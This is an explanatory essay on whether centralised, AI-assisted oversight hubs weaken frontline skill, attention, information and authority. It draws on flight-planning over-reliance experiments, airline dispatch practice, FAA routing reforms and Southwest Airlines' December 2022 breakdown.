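# Does Centralised AI-Mediated Oversight Weaken Frontline Judgment and Local Error Correction?

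## What a central hub changes for the people on the spot

A central hub is a control room, team or software system that receives information from many sites and sends back decisions, alerts or advice. Airlines run operations centres where dispatchers plan and follow each flight. At US airlines, dispatchers share legal responsibility for the flight with the captain. Police forces run real-time crime centres, which combine data from cameras, licence-plate readers, sensors and records and pass information to officers. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistance staff, who respond to queries from driverless cars. People in such hubs increasingly work with AI or other automated tools. AI agents are systems that use tools to carry out long tasks with limited human direction. Here too, each user can supervise their own agent, or a central team can supervise them all.

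In an invented example, a depot supplies parts to garages, which used to order by phone and email. If a small garage that normally bought four brake drums ordered 40, the packer would ring to check, and usually someone had typed an extra nought. The company then routed the orders for all sixty of its depots through one central system, which checks stock and sends each packer a list of shelves and quantities. The list doesn't show which garage placed the order, so the next time one types an extra nought, the packer can't tell that the quantity is unusual and sends out 40 brake drums.

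Perhaps the packer can no longer tell an odd order from an ordinary one. That would be deskilling, a decline in what people can do without the tool or the hub after they have worked with it for a while. Or perhaps the packer could still tell, but nobody at the depot stops to check any more. In that case the depot has lost its local error correction, in which someone close to a mistake notices it and fixes it before it does harm.

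Hubs may erode workers' skill and may let errors through, but either can happen without the other. On the new system's first morning, the packers have lost no skill, yet the forty drums still leave the building. Ten years later, the packers may be very bad at spotting odd orders while fewer bad orders than ever reach the garages, because the central system catches most of them. The loss of skill would then matter mainly on days when the system is down or wrong.

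### Skill, attention, information and authority

To stop the mistaken delivery of forty drums, a packer (or any frontline worker in a similar position) has to be able to judge an order, look carefully at this one, know enough about the garage, and have the authority to hold the parcel. If any one of these is lost, the mistake gets through. The company's records won't show which one was lost, because every case appears as a wrong delivery with no query.

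A depot can test its packers' skill by having them work without the hub on a batch of old-style orders with known errors mixed in. It can then compare their scores with their own earlier scores or with those of packers whose depot never joined. If the packers have lost skill, they need practice to regain it.

That test would miss a loss of attention, since people look harder when they know they are being tested. To measure attention, someone has to leave the hub on, slip wrong orders into the lists on an ordinary day, and count how many the packers send back. Extra training does little for a packer who already knows what an odd order looks like. Workload, pace and well-placed alarms matter more. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support in organisations, draws on older management research which held that bad decisions often come from a failure to notice a problem or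 report it upward, rather than from poor analysis. It adds that once a system routinely delivers proposals with a plausible justification, its support starts to work as "delegated judgement". The risk is over-reliance, which means following a tool's or hub's advice when one's own knowledge or the evidence at hand should have led one to reject it.

The loss of information is the easiest to overlook. If the new list shows "aisle 7, 40 units" but not the garage's name, even the company's best packer, paying full attention, will see nothing odd. The company could test this by putting the name and last year's orders back on half the lists and checking whether the phone calls resume.

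A packer may also see the mistake and have no power to act on it, because the rule is to ship within the hour or because only a supervisor can hold a parcel. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide on paper, from real authority, which belongs to whoever in practice decides. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies the distinction to AI at work by asking whether a tool's output goes to the worker who does the task or to a supervisor. One test is to ask packers in confidence which orders they would have stopped, and compare the answer with the orders they did stop. The remedy is a change of rules, for instance a right to override, meaning to depart from what the hub or its algorithm prescribed. Control can follow one of three patterns:

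- management by directive, where the centre decides;
- management by permission, where the local party proposes and the centre approves;
- management by exception, where the local party acts and the centre steps in only when needed.

One loss can also cause another. A packer who isn't allowed to hold a parcel has little reason to read the order, and a packer who stops reading orders will probably get worse at judging them. A study done five years later could then find a real loss of skill caused by the rule against holding parcels, and retraining alone would not fix it.

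### What the local person knows, and what automation leaves over

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) makes the classic economic argument for leaving decisions to people on the spot. It argues against central planning of whole economies, but its reasoning also applies to firms. Much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine stands idle or which ship has room in its hold this week. This knowledge goes out of date quickly. It also cannot reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians have to group items that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Hayek thought that production runs smoothly only through constant small corrections, very close to local error correction, with "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver".

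Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discusses process plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Manual skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice when they have to take over. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Operators learn how a plant behaves only through practice and feedback, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

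Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing them. Manual operators also used to arrive up to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly step in lacks that understanding. A deeper problem is that if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good standard for checking it, which is why Bainbridge called the job "an impossible task".

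The paper is short and bases its argument on other people's experiments. It doesn't estimate how much skill people lose or how fast. Researchers have since tried to measure this in endoscopists, pilots and programmers. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, used case studies from three domains and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

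### The case for the hub

Neither argument shows that the packer's judgment is better than the hub's. An order of forty drums for one garage is probably a typing error, but the same jump at thirty garages on one morning may be due to a safety recall, and no single packer can see that pattern. Hayek granted that the "man on the spot" cannot decide on local facts alone and needs some outside information, which prices provide in a market. Inside a firm, a hub can provide it. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, notes that a good deal of hard-to-write-down expertise sits at headquarters, and that advanced AI could make it available elsewhere, so that the owner of one restaurant could forecast demand in ways that once took a large company's resources.

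A hub can also apply one rule evenly, where two depots might treat the same order differently. Local discretion is not always worth protecting. In *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) evaluated a pilot of two algorithms in an inspections department. Both predicted substantially better than existing practice, yet decisions did not improve. Inspectors often overrode the recommendations, partly to serve the organisation's other goals, but the overrides did not improve outcomes.

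Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case directly. It turns local know-how into data that a firm can copy to headquarters, and it raises the amount of data that headquarters can digest. Their model compares central with local ownership of a firm's assets. Let λ be the factor by which a local manager's extra effort gains value when headquarters directs the sites jointly. Let α be the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could realise alone. With N similar sites, of which headquarters can process K, central ownership is sure to come out ahead if

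λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten sites and α = 0.5, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 1.6 if headquarters can process all ten sites, and by about 3.2 if it can process only five. Better AI raises K and so lowers the required multiplier. However, the model is about incentives to invest and has no term for mistakes made by the centre, which is where local error correction is valuable.

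This change predates modern AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies ran a system that told each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote the company's co-founder, Debbi Fields, as saying, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." They also name conditions that still favour the local person, including rare cases on which a system has little data and decisions too urgent to send to the centre and back. Rare cases are a source of brittleness, a tool's tendency to give poor advice in situations its designers did not foresee. On urgent decisions, *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a wider central picture can improve coordination but is older by the time it arrives.

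### Which technologies move decisions up or down

So theory points both ways, and the best-known attempt to settle the question with data is *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014). The paper opens with the puzzle that the computer revolution shrank the ambassador's job but enlarged the nurse's. Ambassadors once decided matters of war and peace and now take directions from home, while nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor. The paper's explanation is that the revolution had two parts, with easier access to information letting people on the spot solve more problems themselves and better communication making it easier to ask the boss.

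The underlying model is simple. A worker learns to handle the most common problems, up to some point z, and refers the rest upward, so this is management by exception. Learning one more problem costs a. Asking about it costs h units of a manager's time, each worth m, multiplied by f(z), the frequency with which that problem comes up. The firm stops training the worker where the two costs balance:

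a = h × m × f(z).

Workers gain less from learning to solve rarer problems, because those problems come up less often. If learning becomes easier, workers learn to solve more of them and make more decisions themselves. They make fewer decisions themselves if asking for help becomes easier.

Bloom and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries, matching a 2006 telephone survey of plant managers with records of installed software. Plant managers had more say over investment, hiring and new products in firms with enterprise resource planning software, which joins a company's records into one database. Shop-floor workers had more say over pace and tasks in plants with computer-aided design and manufacturing tools. Intranets were associated with less autonomy for plant managers. The estimate for workers was also negative, but too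 imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The shifts were modest. A rise of about 20 percentage points in the use of planning software went with 0.038 standard deviations more autonomy for plant managers, and a similar rise in the use of intranets went with 0.040 less. But Bloom and colleagues consider this substantial, because a 38% change in the share of graduates on the staff would have about the same effect. They used firms' distance from the home town of SAP, the leading planning-software company, and national differences in telecom prices to argue that the technology caused the change. These findings are about authority, and the survey did not measure whether anyone's judgment got better or worse, or who caught mistakes.

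Information technology can also move decisions away from local managers. The Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor* reports a study by Eva Labro, Mark Lang and Jim Omartian of more than 25,000 US plants in 2010 and 2015. Plants that used more predictive analytics, software that forecasts demand or defects from past data, left fewer decisions to their managers. Labro's explanation is that the data replaced what only the plant manager used to know. Lehmann (2026), in *HR analytics*, argues that analytics can either shrink or increase the local person's advantage, so theory alone cannot settle the direction. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) predicts that where AI keeps strengthening the centre, autonomy will fall in most jobs except those that manage the AI, but it offers this as a proposition to test. The effect probably depends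 heavily on who receives the forecasts.

### Automation and centralisation are different changes

Automation moves a decision from a person to a machine, while centralisation moves it away from the site. When Bloom and colleagues add a machine to their model, it takes over the most routine tasks, which leaves the worker with fewer tasks and the manager's share unchanged. If the design and manufacturing tools had mainly automated tasks, workers who had them should have had less autonomy, but they had more.

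The depot could have had centralisation or automation alone. A clerk at headquarters could read every order and phone the packers with instructions, which is roughly what happened to the ambassador. Or each packer could have a program on the bench that checks orders, with no headquarters involved, which is closer to Bainbridge's control room. The two changes often arrive together because software makes it practical for one centre to handle sixty depots, and the combined data from sixty depots make the software better.

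The distinction matters for reading evidence. Automation mainly threatens skill and attention, while centralisation mainly threatens information and authority, so a study of one says little about the other. Centralisation also does something that a lone machine beside a lone operator does not. Sixty packers who each read the original orders give sixty depots an independent check, one that does not fail for the same reason the first decision went wrong. If they all pack from one central list without question, a single fault in the list can reach every depot at once. (Sixty copies of the same bench program would share their faults too, even with no centre.)

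A clean test would compare the same work with and without the hub, ideally with depots assigned at random, and would measure how well packers perform when the hub is off and when it is wrong. If packers do well with the hub off and the full orders in front of them, but pass bad lists when it is on, they have kept their skill, and the problem is attention, information or authority. If they do badly both times, and did well before they had the hub, deskilling is the more likely explanation. To separate the effects of automation from those of centralisation, the company would need two more groups of depots, one with the remote clerk and one with the bench program.

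Researchers would have to plant the wrong lists, because ordinary records leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. The trial would need to run for at least several months, since packers can lose authority overnight but presumably lose skill slowly. Researchers would also have to count every bad order that garages send in, including those the central system stops before any packer sees them. Otherwise, they could blame the hub for a drop in the errors packers catch when fewer errors were reaching them.

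## Flight-planning experiments: what a poor computer suggestion did to pilots and dispatchers

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested how thirty airline pilots handled computer advice that was sometimes wrong. The researchers built three versions of a program that helps a planner reroute an airliner around bad weather. The versions differed in how much the computer suggested, and the researchers included one problem for which they knew its suggestion would be poor. Each pilot worked alone, with no central hub, and could call up all the weather data and choose any route, so a lack of information or authority cannot explain a bad choice.

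### Three versions of one tool

Airliners rarely fly exactly the route planned before take-off. Storms move, traffic builds up or a passenger falls ill, and the crew, the airline's dispatcher and air traffic controllers work out a change. The researchers' program showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, the current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead. A second screen listed the turbulence on each leg of a route and compared up to four routes by arrival time, remaining fuel and distance.

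In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer filled in the altitudes, times and fuel. In the on-request version, the pilot could also set a destination and the most turbulence and rain he would accept, and the computer would find the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had all of these features and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the problem appeared, with the limits set to no turbulence and no rain. The researchers told these pilots that they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own.

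The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each version and spent about half of a three-hour session training them. All the pilots then worked on the same four problems in the same order, thinking aloud. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group did the following.

| | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
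|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: chose a slower southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: worked out more than one kind of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4: chose the shorter northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |

(The pilots in the sketching group never saw the computer's routes. They count in the first and third rows if they drew the same route themselves.)

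### Where the computer's routes helped

Case 2 was a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, with a solid line of thunderstorms across its path. The storm at the southern end looked smaller on the map, which made a southern detour tempting, but the flight would meet headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind map. The computer included the winds in its calculations, and only one of the twenty pilots who could get a route from it went south.

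In Case 1, a flight from Portland to Northbrook, Illinois, all thirty pilots passed north of the storm, but at different distances from it. The computer's route passed the storm and soon turned back towards the destination, close to the storm's forecast position. Eighteen of the twenty pilots with access to computer routes chose it, while six of the ten sketching pilots stayed further north.

Layton and colleagues attribute the difference to how the pilots had to work. Pilots who drew their own routes had to zoom in and pick each navigation point, and at one point they had to choose between a leg that skirted the forecast storm and one that kept well clear of it. This led them to wonder what would happen if the storm moved further than predicted. Pilots who received a finished route mostly viewed it on the national map, saw that it missed the storm and checked the time and fuel. This did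 no harm, since all the routes were reasonable. The researchers had not predicted the difference and admitted that they too had overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast.

### A forecast taken as fact

In Case 3, uncertainty in the forecast made the computer's suggestion risky. The flight ran from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas, through widely scattered thunderstorms. Some reached 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. With the limits set to no turbulence and no rain, the computer produced an eastern route between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas can grow fast, and these two might have merged. The program was brittle because it treated the forecast as certain and could not allow for that possibility. A pilot who allowed light turbulence and light rain got a much better western route from the same program.

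One of the ten sketching pilots chose the eastern route, against three in the on-request group and four in the automatic group.

Those four pilots generally looked at alternatives before accepting the computer's suggestion. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the on-request group. Several of them drew a western route, or had the computer find one, then rejected it solely because the turbulence display showed moderate turbulence over the last third of the flight. With no other route in mind, they went back to the suggestion. They showed no sign of having asked whether the gap between the eastern storms would stay open. The psychologist Amos Tversky called this habit elimination by aspects, in which a person discards an option because it fails on one criterion and never weighs it as a whole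 against the others.

The pilots knew enough to reject the eastern route. *Enroute Flight Planning*, a progress report (Smith and McCoy, 1991), quotes one pilot who was thinking aloud about a forecast during the experiment, "Where did this idea of the forecast come from and how reliable is it?" The report also says that the four pilots in the automatic group who chose the eastern route judged it a very poor choice when the researchers questioned them minutes later.

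Layton and colleagues dislike calling this "overreliance" because the word doesn't help a designer decide what to change. The word still fits, but these pilots were working hard while they over-relied on the tool. The automatic group opened the most alternatives of the three, so a company that measured its staff's independence by that count would have rated this group highest.

Pilots who sketched their routes also made mistakes. The one sketching pilot who chose the eastern route decided each leg separately, turning away from the nearest storm each time, and ended up between two worse ones. Another went all the way around the eastern side of the weather and burned 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Some pilots planned the first part of the flight from the forecast map when they should have used the current weather, apparently without noticing which map was open.

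### How much ten pilots per group can establish

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports that one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The difference was four pilots against one. If the version of the tool made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). Pooling the two groups that could get computer routes, which gives seven of twenty pilots against one of ten, lowers that figure only to about 21%. An experiment would need roughly 30 to 40 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 10% and 40%.

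The benefit in Case 2 has somewhat better support, since a difference of four of ten against one of twenty would arise by chance about 3% of the time. For Case 1, the same test on eighteen of twenty against two of ten gives well under 0.1%. The best-established result is therefore that pilots who could get a finished route from the computer tended to take it. Case 1 also provides a plausible reason, which is that they thought less about the forecast being wrong. In Case 3, which was a single problem, the same tendency led to a poor choice. That makes the Case 3 result more believable than the 30% alone would make it, though the size of the effect remains very uncertain. The researchers also picked that problem because they knew the program would do badly on it, so the result can't be used to estimate how often such problems come up.

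In Case 4, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans past an isolated storm near Dallas, the computer's suggestion had at most a slight influence on the pilots' choices. A third of the pilots chose a southern route, accepting about 2% more fuel and three more minutes to keep away from the storm, which was drifting north-east. Layton and colleagues say there is no objective way to decide which pilots were right. This makes it hard to measure independent judgment by counting overrides, since a pilot can have good reasons to follow a suggestion or depart from it.

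The experiment measures over-reliance while the advice is on the screen. It doesn't measure deskilling, since the pilots used the tool for only about an hour and a half after training.

### Dispatchers, and the question of timing

A companion report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Smith et al. (1997) discussed the dispatchers and the thirty pilots together in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. They concluded that a recommendation shown early in a person's own evaluation changes how that person sees the situation and compares the alternatives. A poor recommendation can strongly influence the person to make a poor decision. The abstract states this for both professions together and gives no separate counts. This is some evidence that the effect is not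 limited to pilots, who do this kind of planning less often than dispatchers.

The 1997 paper also describes four sources of brittleness. A designer may fail to foresee a situation, or may foresee it but misjudge how the system will behave. Programmers may implement a sound design incorrectly. Or the designer may knowingly use a simplified model because a better one would cost too much or the technology for it isn't available. The flight-planning tool's brittleness seems to come mainly from this last source, since its designers knew that it ignored the uncertainty in forecasts. The usual safeguard in all these cases is to have a person make the final decision, but the experiments show that the safeguard's effectiveness depends on what the tool has already shown that person.

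It is harder to tell whether the timing of the suggestion matters than the 1997 conclusion implies. In the pilots' Case 3, the results were almost the same when the computer showed a route automatically (four of ten) as when it showed one only on request (three of ten). Pilots in the on-request group could ask early, and at least one did after only a brief look at the weather. No version withheld the suggestion until pilots had made their own plan. The comparison between the sketching group and the others therefore tests the effect of seeing a computer route at all.

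The counts also contain an unexplained discrepancy. In 1991, with most of the pilots tested, Smith and McCoy reported that none of the nine pilots in the on-request group had chosen the eastern route. The published figure is three of ten. Only one more pilot was due to join that group, so at least two of the original nine seem to have changed category, perhaps because the researchers later used a broader definition of the eastern route. The early count would have supported the idea that volunteered advice does more damage than requested advice, but the published count gives it almost no support.

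A later experiment did vary the order. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested a program that helps military planners list the ways an enemy might position its forces. Eighteen members of the US armed forces each worked through three scenarios. In one, they saw the program's list before making their own. In the other two, they first made a list by hand, then either chose between the two lists or revised their own. In one of the scenarios, the program's list left out every arrangement in which the enemy guarded all the approaches.

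The program raised the average quality of the lists, as scored by two evaluators with Army experience. The gain came from the thirteen less experienced planners, while the five experts showed no significant change. Even on the faulty scenario, average quality did not fall. But some planners repeated the program's omission (the paper gives the number as three in one place and five in another), whereas only one planner made that mistake when working by hand.

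Four of the five who copied the omission had made their own list first, so Hayes and colleagues found no sign that working first protects people, though their data can't rule it out. About two-thirds of the planners would have started by hand on any given scenario, so three or four of the five copiers would be expected to come from that group if the order made no difference. Hayes and colleagues also point out that Weasel left good options off a list, whereas the flight-planning tool suggested a single risky route, which may be the more dangerous kind of failure.

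This evidence makes it reasonable to think that people who have worked on a problem themselves will be better at spotting a bad suggestion, and Case 1 gives a mechanism. But the direct test is too small to confirm this, so letting people think first remains a good guess about how to design these systems.

### Ordinary days and rare ones

The same tool improved decisions in Case 2 and probably worsened them in Case 3, so its overall value depends on how often each kind of problem arises and how serious the mistakes are. Suppose the pilots' results hold exactly, and one rerouting in a hundred resembles Case 3 while the rest resemble Case 2. Moving from the sketching version to the automatic one would then save an average of 3.2 minutes on each rerouting like Case 2, because four pilots in ten would avoid an 8-minute loss. Over 10,000 reroutings, the airline would save roughly 530 hours of flying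 and put about 30 more aircraft on a poor route.

The airline would see the 530 hours in its fuel bills. It would probably miss most of the 30 poor routes, because an aircraft that flies between two storms usually gets through and is recorded as a normal arrival. An airline that judged the tool by its records would conclude that it was almost entirely beneficial.

Airlines now face this choice. Kwon, in the magazine *Aerospace America*, describes AI software that some dispatchers use to search weather, congestion and other data faster than a person can. A modern program could account for uncertainty in forecasts, which would fix the flaw seen in Case 3, but it would probably still handle some other situations badly.

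Layton and colleagues drew practical advice from their results, most of it untested. The computer could show the best route on each side of a storm instead of a single route, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. It could also warn the pilot when a route runs close to a developing storm, or avoid suggesting such a route. They cautioned that pilots might then focus on the options offered and overlook a better one. They also rejected the simple rule of keeping people involved by giving them more of the work, because the sketching pilots were fully involved and still made serious mistakes.

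They also suggested having a second person review routes, with the flight crew checking the dispatcher's proposals or the dispatcher checking the crew's. The second person may know something the first didn't. But a captain who receives a finished route from a dispatcher is in much the same position as the pilots in the automatic group, because both start with a reasonable-looking route already drawn on the map. Case 1 suggests that the captain would check whether the route misses the storm, but would be less likely to ask what happens if the storm moves.

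## Airline dispatch: how control is divided between cockpit, airline and traffic managers

In US airline service, if a captain checks only that a finished route avoids a storm, the dispatcher needs to consider where the storm is going. Section 121.533 of the federal aviation rules, reproduced in the Federal Aviation Administration's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), makes the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight, so in effect either can stop it from leaving. After take-off, the captain has full authority over the aircraft. The dispatcher must follow the flight's progress, send the crew any information they need for safety, and cancel or replan the flight if either of them thinks it cannot continue safely. AirlineGeeks' *Airline Dispatchers* (2025) describes the same division of duties as current practice.

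The rule gives every flight a second check, which is fairly independent because the two people see different things. The dispatcher can see how weather is developing across a region, while the captain knows how the aircraft is behaving and what air traffic controllers are asking for. But both work for the same airline, which has a schedule to keep. US accident investigators have recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instruct airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule, according to FAA guidance.

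### A flight from Dallas to Miami

*Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System* (Smith, Billings and colleagues, 1999) describes a flight on which this check first worked and then failed. A Boeing 727 left Dallas for Miami on a route down the west coast of Florida. Before departure, the captain could have refused the plan if, for instance, it provided too little fuel. As the aircraft crossed the Florida panhandle, the dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms from Tampa Bay to Miami that the crew couldn't yet see. He called the captain and recommended turning east and flying down the Atlantic coast to reach Miami ahead of the weather. The captain agreed and a controller approved the change.

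The next controller refused the new route because of heavy traffic along the east coast. The aircraft turned back to the west coast and slowed to 180 knots, which burned more fuel. The crew did not tell the dispatcher, who was responsible for about 30 other flights and thought he had dealt with this one. The storm moved as he had predicted, so nothing drew his attention back to the flight.

The storm then closed Miami, and the aircraft had to circle and wait. The captain called the dispatcher only at this point. A diversion normally gives the two another chance to check each other, since the dispatcher may know that an airport is about to close and the captain may know that the aircraft can't reach it. But by now thunderstorms had either closed the usable alternative airports or lay between them and the aircraft. Low on fuel, the crew flew through the line of storms into Miami, in very heavy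 turbulence. Nobody was seriously hurt.

Everyone involved seems to have been competent. The crew and the controller had the authority to change the route but lacked information about the wider weather. The dispatcher had that information but did not know about the change. The rules required the crew to tell him about any "significant" change of plan, but they had to judge what was significant without seeing the weather that made this change matter.

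Smith and colleagues consider two remedies. The first is better weather displays in the cockpit, which would probably have led the crew to look at the weather in south Florida before accepting the controller's route. But crews with such displays might call their dispatchers less often, which would weaken the second check. Airlines also can't add displays for every possible situation without giving pilots more information than they can handle.

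The other remedy is software that alerts the dispatcher when a flight's route changes significantly. Dispatchers might then come to rely on the alerts and miss a case that the designers had not foreseen. The hardest cases would be flights that needed to change course and didn't, because software that detects a missing action is harder to write. Smith and colleagues suggest that using several remedies together may be best, so that if one fails, another can still catch the problem.

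They based these warnings on earlier research into how people work with automation, not on counts of calls to dispatchers before and after a new display. The warning about alerts goes beyond the flight-planning experiments because it concerns dispatchers who receive no alert and so have nothing to question. Pilots in the experiments saw a poor suggestion and could at least question it.

### Letting airlines choose their routes

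A dispatcher is part of the hub to the captain, but is the local party when dealing with the FAA, whose traffic managers control the flow of aircraft nationwide. In the 1990s the FAA gave airlines much of the choice of routes in two steps, moving through all three forms of management.

Under management by directive, traffic managers told an airline which route a flight could use. They knew where traffic was building up but not what each route would cost the airline. In 1992 the FAA moved to management by permission, which let airlines ask for a different route. One airline made 15,279 requests in a year, won approval for 75% of them and saved an estimated 13.4 million pounds of fuel. The airline staff who made the requests also learned where and when bottlenecks formed, because they spoke regularly to traffic managers. But the system needed extra staff, and the airlines thought traffic managers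 were sometimes too cautious.

In 1995 the FAA adopted management by exception for many flights. Airlines filed the route they wanted, and traffic managers stepped in when weather or congestion required it. Dispatchers gained the authority to choose routes but lost the conversations that had taught them about traffic. One dispatcher complained to Smith and colleagues that "there's no feedback. Nobody's getting smarter."

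To measure the effect on fuel use, Smith and colleagues collected five months of fuel data from one major airline. Its planning software predicted that the freely chosen routes would save 17.7 million pounds of fuel compared with the FAA's preferred routes. They then examined 267 regular flights, each defined by route, departure time and aircraft type. Of these, 94 (35%) routinely burned more fuel than predicted, and about 20 burned enough extra to cancel the whole predicted saving. A Dallas–Orange County flight, for example, should have saved an average of 759 pounds but burned 1,013 pounds more than predicted.

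Chance would explain only about 13 of the 94 at the 5% significance level used. But Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the planning software might have underestimated fuel use on some flights, and they had no matching check of its accuracy on the preferred routes. Their second study is more convincing because it shows the cause. In the summer of 1996, students watched 189 flights from Los Angeles to Dallas on a traffic display. Dispatchers often chose a route north of the restricted airspace at White Sands in New Mexico. Around the midday rush, too many aircraft converged on that side of Dallas, so traffic managers sent some back to the southern route. This happened to the two flights timed to arrive in the rush on 30 of the 83 occasions observed. The northern route was expected to save the rerouted aircraft about 4% of their fuel, but they burned slightly more than the software had predicted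 for the southern route.

Smith and colleagues still thought that the programme's benefits probably exceeded its costs, but argued that it could have saved more if the people who gained control had also gained the knowledge to use it. They thought that requiring permission for routine planning again would take too much labour, so they proposed software that would show dispatchers afterwards where their plans kept going wrong. The airline had filed the same route for one Chicago–Atlanta flight 21 times in a month, and the aircraft burned an average of 20% more fuel than the uncorrected estimate.

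The cause of poor local judgment here differs from the one Bainbridge described. The dispatchers were making more decisions than before, but they got little useful practice because nobody told them why their plans had failed.

### When airlines need a referee

Better information does not help when each airline gains by doing something that delays the others. When heavy snow leaves an airport with only one runway open, each airline has a reason to de-ice its aircraft immediately and join the queue for take-off. If they all do so, the queue can grow so long that some aircraft need de-icing again, which at the time cost $1,200 to $1,500 per aircraft. Even dispatchers who understood the problem would lose their airline's place by waiting. Smith and colleagues conclude that such cases need a neutral referee with the power to direct the airlines. Boston's airport was using a computer to allocate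 departure slots.

A central traffic manager can still leave airlines a good deal of choice. When bad weather reduced how many aircraft an airport could accept, the FAA used to hold particular flights on the ground. It later gave each airline a number of arrival slots and let the airline decide which of its flights would use them. The FAA didn't need to know, for example, which flight had the most connecting passengers, because the airline already knew.

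In New York, traffic managers took over from the airlines the decision about how high some short flights would fly. When a block of high-altitude airspace was busy, the managers sometimes had to stop all departures for about 45 minutes. They could often avoid this by keeping two to four short flights at a lower altitude, but nobody could tell which ones until shortly before take-off. Airlines therefore approved both altitudes in advance, gave the aircraft enough fuel for either and exempted any flight that couldn't go low. The traffic managers then chose on the day, with the crew's agreement. The centre had the latest information, so Hayek's argument for deciding close to the facts supported letting the centre choose.

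### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

In December 2022, Southwest Airlines' operations centre lost track of the crews it was directing. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) reports 16,900 cancelled flights and more than two million stranded passengers.

Southwest's chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson, described what happened in testimony printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2024). A winter storm shut down most of the airline's flying at Denver and Chicago Midway, where a quarter of its flight crews begin and end their duties. Crews generally work three-day sequences of flights around the country, so when a crew couldn't start, its later flights elsewhere had no one to fly them. As the storm moved east, communication broke down between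 the operations centre, the airport control centres and the crew schedulers. Southwest began cancelling flights shortly before departure, and schedulers couldn't record the changes fast enough. The scheduling software kept running, but it couldn't reassign crews without up-to-date records of what they were doing.

The crews knew where they were and whether they had flown, but they could not get this information to the centre. Casey Murray, the president of the pilots' union, told the same committee in *Written Testimony of Captain Casey Murray* (2023) that crews spent hours on hold, if they got through at all. Schedulers had to track crews by hand, which led to more calls and longer waits. Dispatchers used a different program, which rearranged aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews, so its plans could assume pilots who weren't available. Dispatchers and schedulers couldn't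 easily fix this in person either. KSL's *Southwest explains its meltdown to Congress* quotes a message sent to a cockpit about the schedulers: "we aren't allowed to walk over and talk to them."

According to Murray, nearly all the flights Southwest cancelled had a captain and first officer assigned at the time. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day were travelling as passengers to their next assignment, and the airline could not reassign some of them to fly the aircraft they were on. It also operated 517 empty flights to reposition aircraft and crews, many on routes where it had cancelled passenger flights.

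The union was in dispute with management, and its figures come from its own analysis. The Transportation Department penalised Southwest for poor customer service, late notifications and slow refunds, so the penalty does not confirm either side's account of the scheduling failure. But both sides agree the centre's records fell behind. In its review summary, Southwest Airlines (2023) blames a shortage of winter equipment, waves of late cancellations that forced staff into slow manual work, and "compartmentalized communications".

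Letting a captain, a first officer and a cabin crew at the same airport take the nearest aircraft might have saved Southwest some flights. But a crew doesn't know which of several flights most needs it, and taking one may leave another without a crew a thousand miles away. The crews had information about themselves that the centre lacked, but only the centre could have seen how all the crews and aircraft fitted together. Southwest eventually made the problem smaller by cutting its schedule by about two-thirds for three days. It used the time to get crews and aircraft into position, and returned to normal on 30 December.

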